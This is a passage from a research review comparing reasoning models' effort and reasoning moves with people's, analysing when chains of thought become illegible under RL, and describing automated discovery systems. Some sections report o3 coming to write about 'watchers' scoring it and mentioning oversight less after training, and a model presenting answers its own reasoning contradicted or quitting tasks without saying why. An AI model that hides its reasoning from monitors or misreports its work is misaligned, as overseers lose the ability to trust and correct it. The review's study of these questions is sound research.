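The arithmetic results are more informative. Carrying a digit slowed people down significantly when the sums were written in numerals but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed much the same pattern, but the smaller model's largely did not. The calculation is the same in both formats, so the number of arithmetic steps can't easily explain the pattern.

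*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) uses a task whose difficulty is harder to detect from its form. Each question gives the beginning and end of a short story, and the solver picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened in between. In one question, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end people have to make something seem like part of the act. The correct explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the other is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

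Arthur timed 120 people on 160 such questions and adjusted for the length of the text. Correlations with the human times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. Even the best model accounted for only about 35% of the predictable variation in those times. The correlation was 0.33 for R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance. This experiment therefore doesn't establish that reasoning training brought the models closer to people.

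People and models also tended to fail on the same questions. People were right 82.5% of the time on questions that R1 answered correctly, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%, so some of the questions R1 got wrong may have misled people too, or their official answers may be debatable. A model can therefore make fewer mistakes than people overall but still tend to make them on the same questions.

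Effort can also reflect social associations, though not all models resemble people in this respect. In implicit association tests, people are usually slower to pair concepts that conflict with familiar stereotypes. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) found that R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini similarly used more tokens on such pairs. For race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens on the stereotypical pairs. Differences in post-training may explain this, but the three models also differ in many other ways.

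### People give up where models keep going

Comparisons across problems can hide differences in how people and models handle the same problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues and from the original human experiments. On 400 ARC puzzles, reasoning models tended to write more for those that took people longer, although the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. DeepSeek-V3 showed no such tendency.

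Wang then compared successes and failures on the same puzzle. People took about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while models wrote more on failed attempts. The ratio of effort on successes to effort on failures was about half as large for models as for people. Estimates from a set of intuitive reasoning problems were in the same direction. On a third set, about relations between items, the result depended on the method of analysis, and each model made only five to eight errors.

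Many people who failed apparently gave up early. In the fastest quarter of failed human attempts, the median participant made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed chains of thought on these puzzles contained more hesitant phrases, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful ones of similar length.

This persistence resembles what *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović and Patel, 2025) calls rumination. In that study, R1 often returned to ways of framing a problem that it had already explored, and reasoning beyond a certain length could make its answers worse.

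Outcome-based RL could encourage such persistence, because rewarding correct answers does not discourage long attempts unless developers also penalize length. A person in an experiment has a reason to stop early, since they have other uses for the time. But DeepSeek-V3 also wrote more when it was wrong on the relational problems, so reasoning training is probably not the only cause. Wang had only one attempt per puzzle from each model, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. Comparing repeated attempts by a base model and its RL-trained version would be a better test.

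### The same moves in a different order

Effort measures how much a model writes, but not how it uses that text. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a task designed to separate gathering evidence from drawing conclusions. Extended reasoning was the main factor behind strong performance, and it greatly improved the models' ability to combine evidence into a decision.

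Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared reasoning moves more broadly. They listed 28 elements from cognitive science, such as setting goals, checking results, backtracking and judging one's own knowledge. They then looked for these elements in 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and in 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. The people worked on 30 problems that the models also attempted.

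The models used nearly all the elements found in human reasoning but differed from people in when they used them. The models most often started building a solution before working out what the problem involved. In both groups, successful reasoning began with identifying the problem's important features and constraints. When people went wrong, their reasoning became less coherent and they commented more on their own uncertainty, whereas the models' incorrect reasoning remained highly coherent. On open-ended problems, the models monitored their own progress less than people did.

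Some of these differences come from habit rather than a lack of ability. When Li and colleagues instructed models to follow the order of moves found in successful traces, the strongest models' accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems and by 18.8 points on dilemmas, but weaker models became less accurate.

These results fit the finding by Venhoff and colleagues that RL mainly teaches a model when to use moves it already has. If so, RL acts on the part of reasoning where models and people differ most. We don't yet know whether it widens or narrows that difference, because Li and colleagues didn't compare the models with their base models. RL may have taught the models to start solving too early, or they may have learned this from the worked solutions in their pretraining data, which usually leave out the time a person spent understanding the problem.

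## Measure and interpret changes in written reasoning

To compare reasoning moves, researchers need to be able to read a model's chain of thought, and they usually can. But some reasoning models write passages that a person wouldn't, with words repeated for no clear reason, a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence, or long strings of abbreviations and symbols. Such text may sometimes be a sign that RL has pulled the model away from human thought, but a faulty server or a later stage of training can also produce it. Even a readable chain of thought can have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

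### Why the wording can drift

Outcome-based RL doesn't reward wording or method, so a chain of thought in clear English gets the same reward as one close to gibberish if both end in the same answer. In the standard objective, only the KL penalty discourages strange wording, and its strength depends on the coefficient β. Suppose the reference model gives a word a probability of 1 in 100,000 at some point in a text, and the trained model always writes it there. That one word adds ln 100,000, or about 11.5, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the penalty for that word is 1.15, more than the whole reward for a correct answer. At β = 0.001, it is about 0.01, and many recent recipes omit the penalty.

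That leaves the wording free to change, and one possible cause is chance. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, compares a model to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game. RL reinforces accidents in a successful attempt, such as a word the model happened to repeat after some good reasoning, just as it reinforces pointless detours.

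Most of this effect should cancel out over many attempts, because attempts with the same good reasoning and no stumble earn the same reward. Suppose 16 attempts reach the same point, each has a 50% chance of continuing with a meaningless word, and 8 of them succeed. On average, the word is equally common among successes and failures. In a single group, however, its share among successes typically differs from its share among failures by around 25 percentage points, and the update makes the word more or less likely accordingly. After n such groups, these chance differences add up to about 0.25 × √n, while a real advantage of 1 percentage point adds up to 0.01 × n, which is larger after 625 groups.

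On this simple model, long training should favour useful habits over useless ones. This may not happen if early accidents make a word almost universal in some context, because RL then has very few attempts without the word for comparison.

Some developers also reward shorter reasoning, because long chains of thought cost money to generate. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. A length penalty rewards the model for compressing its text, whether or not people can still read it.

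Meta saw gibberish decline and then rise while training its Code World Model. In a passage quoted by a commenter on 1a3orn's essay, Meta reports that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in RL, but can increase later when some successful attempts happen to contain it, especially in long software tasks.

### A disputed measure of legibility

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose measured how readable the reasoning of 14 models was. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, an early reasoning model from the Qwen family, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent text in their final answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Larger models tended to reason less legibly than smaller ones trained the same way, and harder questions produced less legible reasoning. When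 Jose cut the reasoning off at a set level of illegibility, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested that the models made some use of text that people couldn't follow.

The R1 results didn't hold up when the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran the test with another hosting company. Anyone can download R1, so many companies host it, and some set it up badly. Nostalgebraist had often seen such copies produce "token soup", a jumble of unrelated words that can appear in the answer as well as the reasoning, and thought Jose's R1 examples looked the same. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist used Novita instead of the original host, Targon, and kept the rest of Jose's set-up. R1 attempted 100 hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark three times each, without the multiple-choice options, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the reasoning.

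| | Targon (original test) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

When Novita ran R1, no chain of thought scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 were mostly just wordy or full of chemical notation. In Jose's published results, 29.4% scored above 7. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies ran R1 with weights compressed to the same 8-bit format, so compression is unlikely to explain the gap.

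The accuracy figures suggest that Targon's copy was the faulty one. On questions where its reasoning had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This comparison is somewhat biased against Targon because nostalgebraist selected the questions based on Targon's bad attempts, and new attempts at Targon might also have gone better. But across all 100 questions, where this selection problem doesn't arise, Novita's share of wrong answers was still more than 11 percentage points lower than Targon's.

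Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose had also heard from others that the grader sometimes gave high illegibility scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. The rerun covered only R1. Jose thought the QwQ results probably depended less on the hosting company, but was not confident.

They still disagreed about whether illegible text helps a model. Jose pointed out that illegible text could be worse than clear reasoning but better than no reasoning. Nostalgebraist agreed with this distinction and had tested only whether clear reasoning does better. In another of Jose's experiments, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, more legible attempts were hardly more accurate overall, because they were more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others.

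### Strange words in OpenAI's models

OpenAI runs o3 itself, so an outside hosting company can't be the cause of the strange wording in the model's reasoning. In one transcript that 1a3orn quotes, o3 writes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Bronson Schoen and colleagues, in a study by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, compared word frequencies in o3's reasoning and in ordinary web text. On science questions, "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning as in web text, and "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common.

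These ratios make o3's writing sound stranger than it is, because the words are rare to begin with. If a word appears once in 10 million words of web text, a ratio of 8,344 means that o3 writes it about once in 1,200 words, which is still common. 1a3orn at first suspected that researchers were showing only the strangest examples. After seeing these counts, 1a3orn accepted that the words are very common but still considered the published examples cherry-picked. The counts also make it unlikely that o3 uses the words to hide its intentions. In alignment tests, where o3 would have had more to hide, "marinade" was less common, at 6,943 times its usual rate.

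Later OpenAI models kept some of these habits. The evaluation organization METR published excerpts of reasoning by GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that include "marinade" and "illusions". GPT-5 also wrote blocks of dots, nearly all exactly 16 dots long. Apollo found that 0.016% of GPT-5's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's. The foreign words usually made sense in their English sentences, and they became more frequent when the model fell into repetitive loops.

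Ordinary words can also take on new meanings during RL. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) compared versions of o3 from different points in its RL, all from before any safety training. Early versions rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" in the test scenarios. Later versions used these words more often, and increasingly to mean something outside the scenario that might be observing or scoring the model. "Redwood", probably from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, became a loose label for almost anything connected with deception, evaluation or alignment.

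This semantic drift is harder to detect than "marinade". Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the changed words only by reading extensively by hand, since a sentence about watchers is grammatical and seems to make sense. A grader that scores legibility would probably pass it. But the change may be less alien than it looks. One reader of 1a3orn's essay noted that "watchers" is familiar religious language that a person might also use if they suspected someone could read their thoughts. On that view, o3 took an existing human meaning and applied it more and more widely.

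### Claude Mythos 5 and the card puzzle

Anthropic's models had been the usual examples of readable reasoning, but in June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model's reasoning was somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and clipped phrasing, and in rare cases almost completely illegible. In about 2,900 test sessions, an investigator model, either a version of Claude Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5 itself, probed Mythos 5's behaviour, and a judge model scored the sessions for reasoning text that was unlike a human's and hard to follow. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher than the three earlier Claude models in the comparison. In one example, it put the Chinese word for "prove" in the middle of an English phrase about a data file.

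The most extreme text came from RL itself. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from across training and found illegible reasoning in a few kinds of task with very long attempts. The reasoning was least legible on a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model started solving the puzzle in ordinary language, but in most of the long attempts its writing gradually became incomprehensible, with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. It usually returned to normal writing shortly before it used a tool or answered a person.

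A patient reader can decode parts of the transcript that Anthropic prints, although it looks like noise at first. The game seems to be a form of solitaire in which spare cells each hold one card. In FreeCell, the best-known game of this kind, a player can move a sequence of cards together only if it is no longer than the number of empty cells plus one. The transcript lists three cards, marks the cells as full, and gives the "chunk-cap" as 1, which matches the FreeCell rule. Other symbols appear to mean that one move depends on another. Rows of skulls follow the dead ends, and the model also swears in German and writes a long scream. The notation for cards and moves serves the same purpose as a player's notes, but the scream is harder to explain as useful bookkeeping.

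A later model's reasoning can be more readable than its predecessor's. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported slightly more illegible reasoning than in Claude Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 was also more capable than Mythos 5 on most tests, so greater ability did not require less readable text in this case.

### Four explanations and their predictions

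1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning and suggests how to tell them apart. The dispute has since centred on four explanations, three of these six and one that 1a3orn developed later.

**Useful compression** means that the model develops a private notation because the notation helps it solve problems better or with fewer tokens. **Undirected semantic drift** means that words change meaning without any benefit. **Leftover habits** are words that RL reinforced by accident and that serve no purpose. **Human shorthand** means that the model copies the way people write rough notes to themselves.

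The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if researchers edited the strange text and let the model continue from there.

| Explanation | Delete the strange text | Rewrite it in plain words | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful compression | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls, or the text gets longer | Fewer tokens for each idea, especially under a length penalty |
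| Undirected drift | Accuracy falls | Little change | Separate training runs drift to different words |
| Leftover habits | Little or no change | Little or no change | Repetition, with weak effects on later tokens |
| Human shorthand | Accuracy falls | Little change in accuracy, but longer text | The same abbreviations and slips in human notes |

Another possible sign is how often each word appears. In human languages, the frequency of the word with rank r, where the most common word has rank 1, roughly follows the Zipf–Mandelbrot law:

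frequency = C / (r + b)^a

C, b and a are constants fitted to the text. 1a3orn expects a working private language to follow this law too, while leftover habits need not. A fit would be weak evidence of such a language, though, because random typing on a keyboard with a space bar produces a similar curve.

The explanations can also combine. A repeated word might begin as an accident, turn out to help, and later acquire a meaning. 1a3orn's essay gives a possible example of the second step, in which o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes that it is going insane and will step back, and then returns to the task. The repetition may have no content but still help the model leave a line of thought that wasn't working, by separating the old reasoning from the new. If so, such text should come in long blocks, and removing it should make repeated attempts less varied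 and so lower pass@k. Even empty repetition isn't clearly unhuman, since a commenter on the essay reports silently chanting "math math math" to get into the right frame of mind.

When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, the model's performance fell slightly. This is weak evidence against purely undirected drift, because correcting a pointless change should not reduce performance. But the result is as consistent with human shorthand as with a new language. A bilingual person who works fastest in a mixture of Chinese and English would also slow down if they couldn't mix them.

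### Evidence that models copy human notes

The shorthand explanation rests mainly on 1a3orn's study of DeepSeek V3.2. 1a3orn gave the model logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model began each chain of thought in fairly complete sentences, but later dropped verbs and the spaces after commas, and used forms of "be" such as "is" and "are" less often. Since DeepSeek had trained the model with a length penalty, this looked like the start of a compressed language.

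Yet abbreviating the animals' names reduced the number of letters without reducing the number of tokens, which is what the length penalty depends on.

| Full word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

One later passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 when 1a3orn restored the full words. Shortening "Dog" to "Dg" saves a person a keystroke but makes the text longer in tokens. RL for efficiency would not favor this habit, but a model would pick it up by imitating hurried notes.

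The occasional Chinese words contain a similar clue. In one chain of thought, a model wrote 也不知到, a mistake for 也不知道, which means roughly "also don't know". The last characters are both pronounced *dào*, so people who type Chinese by sound can easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't use a keyboard, so it must have learned the mistake from text that someone had typed.

These details are good evidence of where the shorthand came from, but weaker evidence of why the model uses it. People write polished essays as well as rough notes, and training may have favoured the notes because they tend to be short, even if this particular abbreviation isn't. Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of selection when RL pushed a small model towards one of the formats in its pretraining data. The style can come from human writing and still become common because of RL. To measure how much RL contributed,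 researchers would have to run the same puzzles on V3.2's base model and on versions from before and after RL.

1a3orn also argues more generally that people who work on hard problems sometimes invent notation, as the inventors of calculus did, but they add it to an existing language rather than replace it. Even very dense English prose is still English, 1a3orn adds, and most chains of thought are far less dense. Critics reply that human language stays stable partly because people need others to understand them, and that a chain of thought has no such reader unless the developers supply one. Several people in the discussion compared chains of thought to their own private notes, which they doubted anyone else could follow.

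That comparison suggests a better human baseline than the usual one, legible English prose written for others. The closest human counterpart to a chain of thought is a mathematician's scratch paper or a chess player's muttering, which a grader might well call illegible too.

### Did other developers train for readable text?

Schoen claims that outcome-based RL will change the meanings of a model's words unless developers act to prevent it. Schoen accepts that models aren't inventing a language from nothing, but thinks these changes in meaning are enough to make the reasoning harder to understand.

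The order of events in o3's training supports part of this claim. The new uses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" spread during RL, before safety training. According to Schoen, the long loops of "disclaim" and "illusions" came mostly afterwards, when OpenAI trained the model by SFT on selected chains of thought. Much of the strangeness in the most famous examples of alien reasoning may therefore come from an imitation stage rather than from outcome-based RL. The separation isn't perfect, because excerpts OpenAI published from the version before safety training already contain "illusions" and "vantage" in odd places, though not the long loops.

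Nostalgebraist agrees that the loops probably do nothing but finds even the earlier version of o3 much harder to read than other reasoning models, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, some of them more capable than o3 or trained with more RL. Nostalgebraist argues that if o3's style were the normal result of RL, some other developer who used a simple training recipe and didn't worry about readability should have produced it too. R1-Zero was trained in nearly this way, and in nostalgebraist's experience it was still far more readable than o3.

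Schoen answers that nobody outside the companies knows how they treated the reasoning text. R1 is more readable than R1-Zero partly because DeepSeek took steps to correct R1-Zero's mixed languages and poor readability. Other developers may have done the same without saying so. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it directly trained the reasoning text of earlier models but stopped with Claude 4.5. Even after that, it fine-tuned new models on reasoning from the older ones before their RL, and some reasoning from several models reached the graders by accident. If Anthropic has always influenced Claude's reasoning in such ways, Claude's clear English can't show what RL does on its own.

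As nostalgebraist points out, this answer means that no released model can count against Schoen's theory, because unreadable reasoning is treated as evidence for drift and readable reasoning only as a sign that a developer must have intervened. Direct intervention doesn't always help, either. OpenAI's SFT on chains of thought seems to have made o3's reasoning worse.

Counting models is also misleading, because a model can inherit its style from another. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models on reasoning from o3 or started them from a similar stage. If so, the appearance of "marinade" in both o3 and GPT-5 is one piece of evidence, not two. The history of "wait" similarly depended on which models had learned from other models' reasoning.

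The best evidence would come from successive versions of one model whose full training is public. The small open experiments by Kou and colleagues and by Huan and colleagues suggest that a modest amount of RL doesn't normally disrupt a model's vocabulary. The Mythos 5 card puzzle shows that a much longer run can disrupt it in at least some tasks, even in a model family known for its readability. It is still unknown whether a long run would do so across most tasks if no one tried to keep the text readable.

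### Why reading the text can't settle its function

If a model writes "overshadow overshadow" and then corrects an error, the words could be a private signal that something is wrong, a useless habit that happens to appear after the model detects an error, or a pause that gives it more time to compute. The text would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the words and see whether the answer changes.

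Deleting a passage from a model's reasoning is a useful first step, but it removes computation as well as words, because the model runs its whole network once for each new token. For example, a model might solve 80% of some problems, but only 60% when researchers delete a strange passage from its reasoning. If replacing each token in the passage with a dot restores accuracy to 78%, the model mostly needed the extra computation rather than the words. If dots don't help but a plain-English version does, the model needed the passage's meaning but not its odd wording. If only the original works, its wording carries something that the plain-English version lost.

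Jose's 53% figure can't distinguish between these possibilities by itself, because cutting off the reasoning where it becomes illegible also removes everything after that point, including any later return to clear reasoning. Schoen notes that paraphrasing the illegible sections in Jose's experiments recovered performance in some cases, which suggests that those sections had content that ordinary words could express. Jose instead suspected that odd tokens may be useful mainly because each one triggers another pass through the network, in which case dots might work just as well.

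Edited text is also unfamiliar to the model, so the model might make mistakes even if the edit removed nothing important. Jose raised this difficulty. Researchers can partly address it by making edits of the same size to ordinary passages and measuring how much accuracy drops there too.

The same uncertainty applies to clear text, which people are more likely to take at face value. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its explanation was readable but misdescribed the method it had used. Anthropic found related problems in Mythos 5, which during training sometimes presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be incorrect, or that it hadn't derived. In other cases it stopped a task early, and its internal activity linked the decision to fatigue or a limited token budget. It mentioned neither, though either reason would have been easy to put into words.

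A model's written reasoning can become harder to read without diverging further from its reply. Anthropic's judge scored both illegible reasoning and how often the reasoning would give a misleading impression of the reply, or the reply a misleading impression of the reasoning. Mythos 5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on the second measure, though its reasoning was clearly harder to read than theirs. This doesn't test whether the reasoning caused the answers, since a misleading passage can still affect what follows.

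A change in the written reasoning over training is ambiguous for the same reason. In one of OpenAI's tests, the share of o3's attempts that mentioned oversight or scoring fell from 54.9% at the end of RL to 2.7% in the released model. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about these things or only stopped writing about them.

### What readable reasoning implies about RL

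Byrnes uses the readability of most chains of thought as evidence that language models still get most of their capabilities from imitation, not RL. The inference is reasonable up to a point. If RL had built a model's way of thinking from scratch, the model would be very unlikely to think in English sentences, so the words and much of the structure must come from pretraining.

RL can change a model's methods while leaving most of its wording the same. In the Qwen Pilot Team's token-swapping experiment, a small share of ordinary-looking words accounted for a large gain in accuracy. The countermeasures Schoen describes further weaken the inference from familiar wording to unchanged methods. Fine-tuning a model on clear explanations or rewarding it for keeping to one language makes its text more readable without removing everything RL has taught it.

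Unreadable text is also a poor measure of RL's influence. A badly configured server made R1 look incoherent without any further training. Harmless drift could fill a chain of thought with new words without changing how the model solves problems. The Mythos 5 card notation may record much the same moves a human player would consider.

The strongest case for the opposite of Byrnes's conclusion would be a model that solves problems through steps nobody can translate into ordinary language without losing accuracy. Researchers could look for this in the card puzzle by translating the notation into plain English, letting the model continue from the translation, and seeing whether it still solves the puzzle.

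## Examine what algorithm and science discovery systems produce

Anyone can test a new algorithm or chip without knowing how a computer arrived at it, so a strange solution is easier to judge than a strange chain of thought. In recent years, automated systems have produced algorithms, physics experiments and radio circuits that baffled specialists. Several of the strangest came from programs with no language model, and one set of chips came from a program that doesn't learn at all, so such results don't prove that AI has moved away from human thinking.

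### The loop behind the discoveries

These systems all repeatedly propose candidates, score them automatically, and keep or reinforce the best ones. People decide what the score measures. The systems differ in what proposes the candidates and what carries over between rounds.

AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaDev (2023), both from DeepMind, learn by RL. Like AlphaZero, they treat the task as a game, but with a single player. With each move, AlphaTensor adds one multiplication to a method for multiplying matrices, and AlphaDev adds one instruction to a short program. Rewards for shorter or faster solutions change the weights of a neural network, which then proposes better moves.

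FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), from the same company, use language models that have already finished training. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a round of that system's search:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or research papers.
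3. A language model writes a change to the program. Most proposals come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, and some from the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro.
4. An evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The database stores promising programs for use in later prompts. It deliberately keeps some variety, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

The user also has to supply much of the setup, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists as expert instructions for the task, an initial program to improve, and the evaluator. The language model stays the same throughout, and progress accumulates in the database.

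Other systems have no language model. Some adjust the settings of a design in small steps that improve its score. Others make random changes and undo those that don't help.

### Counting the multiplications in a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying one matrix by another. The schoolbook method needs eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices, because each of the four entries in the answer is a sum of two products. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven.

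Suppose the first matrix has the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has the rows (e, f) and (g, h). The top-right entry of the answer is af + bh. Strassen's method obtains it from two different products:

a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh

Each of the two products also helps to compute another entry, which makes up for the extra work of cancelling the unwanted ah. Seven products are enough to compute all four entries.

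The saving grows with matrix size. We can treat a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are 2 × 2 matrices. Strassen's method then needs seven products of these smaller matrices, and each product takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49.

| Method | Multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | All ordinary numbers |
| Strassen, applied twice (1969) | 49 | All ordinary numbers |
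| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Only arithmetic with 0 and 1 in which 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Real and complex numbers |

Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because a program can apply the method repeatedly. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes six rounds of the method, so the count falls by 12%, from 49⁶ (about 13.8 billion) to 48⁶ (about 12.2 billion). According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on 38 of the 54 sizes of matrix product tried, improved on it in 14, and fell short in two.

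AlphaEvolve's record for 4 × 4 matrices covers only methods that work when the entries are themselves matrices, which lets them be applied repeatedly. Novikov and colleagues note that people already had methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those don't work on such entries. For very large matrices, theorists also had methods in which the number of operations grows far more slowly with matrix size than in Strassen's algorithm or AlphaEvolve's.

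### A strange table from an ordinary program

The new algorithm has the same form as Strassen's. Each of its 48 steps multiplies a weighted sum of entries from one matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the other, then adds the product to the entries of the answer, using further weights. Each step has 48 weights, 16 for each input matrix and 16 for the answer, so the whole algorithm is a table of 2,304 numbers. A computer can check the algorithm exactly by multiplying out the weighted sums.

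Strangely, the table comes with no explanation of why these numbers work. *ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a rival discovery system, criticizes AlphaEvolve because no human can explain why its coefficients are optimal. But nobody knows whether they are optimal, and mathematicians haven't found the minimum number of multiplications even for 3 × 3 matrices.

The complaint also doesn't apply to the program that found the table. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that adjusts the weights until they multiply matrices correctly, and the language models improved it. Novikov and colleagues print an example that took 15 rounds of changes. The new code adds random noise to keep the search from getting stuck, reduces some of the noise over time, penalizes very large weights, and pushes the weights towards whole and half numbers. Comments in the code explain what most of these changes are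 for. A specialist in numerical optimization would recognize the techniques, although Novikov and colleagues call the changes highly non-trivial. The language models wrote fairly conventional code that produced the unfamiliar table when it was run.

A more recent result departed even less from existing methods. The number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two large N × N matrices grows roughly like N^ω, and theorists try to prove smaller upper bounds on ω. The schoolbook method gives a bound of 3, and Strassen's gives about 2.81. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 using the laser method, on which every improvement of the past 40 years has relied.

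That method turns the search for a better bound into an optimization problem. The researchers first reformulated it so they could adjust about 7 million numbers instead of 25,000, which produced about 60% of the improvement. AlphaEvolve then refined their optimizer, which produced the rest. The result came from searching a larger version of a problem people had already set up.

AlphaDev's best-known discovery saved one instruction out of 18 in a routine that sorts three numbers and that programmers had already optimized heavily. At one point, the routine must find the smallest of A, B and C. Earlier steps guarantee that B is no larger than C, so AlphaDev's version just takes the smaller of A and B. RL found an improvement that people had missed but could understand at once.

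### Experiments that looked wrong

The physicist Mario Krenn began using computers to design experiments as a student in Vienna, when his group couldn't find an arrangement of equipment that would produce the quantum effects they wanted. The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* describes how he represented the available components mathematically, left a program searching for combinations overnight (no language model was involved), and found a proposed solution the next morning.

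A later program, PyTheus, designed an experiment for entanglement swapping, which links the quantum states of two particles that have never interacted. It started from a general description of possible experiments and adjusted the settings to reduce the difference between the output and the desired state. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Krenn said he was convinced the design must be wrong because it looked nothing like the standard one from 1993. The program had found a simpler arrangement that used ideas from another area of quantum optics. Krenn's team confirmed the design mathematically, and in December 2024 a group in China reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

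Gravitational-wave detectors use lasers to measure tiny distortions of space. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) simulated a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters that could become many different detectors depending on its settings. Their optimizer, Urania, ran 1,000 searches in parallel from random or previously successful designs. It used about 1.5 million hours of processor time and found 50 designs that beat the comparison detector.

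That comparison was unusually careful because the researchers tuned more than 50 settings of Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors in the United States, for each type of signal. The table gives the largest improvement in sensitivity for each type.

| Signal | Compared with original Voyager | Compared with retuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Broad range of sources | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
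| Mergers of early black holes | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

For early black holes, most of the apparent advantage came from tuning the detector to a particular signal, and a familiar design could be tuned the same way. The new layouts still had a clear advantage in simulation. These are peak figures, and the average improvement for supernovae was only 1.6 times. That could still mean 3.8 times as many detections, because a more sensitive detector covers a larger volume of space. The main comparison leaves out noise from heat, which the researchers analysed separately.

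Rana Adhikari, one of the researchers, told Quanta that the first designs looked like "alien things" with no sense of symmetry or beauty. The team simplified them, but still needed months to work out why one design included a three-kilometre ring to circulate the light before it reached the detector. The ring probably reduced quantum noise using a method that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimated that the idea would have made LIGO 10–15% more sensitive from the start.

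The researchers could also explain a feature shared by most of the designs they studied. LIGO sends one laser beam through a beam splitter into two arms. The new designs shine a separate laser into each arm from the side and put the beam splitter at the corner where the arms meet. This gives the same response as LIGO's layout but allows weaker lasers. One design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses a single 152-watt laser.

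### Chips that resemble QR codes

Engineers usually design radio chips from familiar parts, such as spiral coils, and adjust them until the circuit performs well. Inverse design starts from the required performance and searches for any shape that achieves it. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton used deep learning to design wireless chips this way. Princeton University (2025) says the layouts often defy intuition but outperform traditional chips. Sengupta told The Engineer, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

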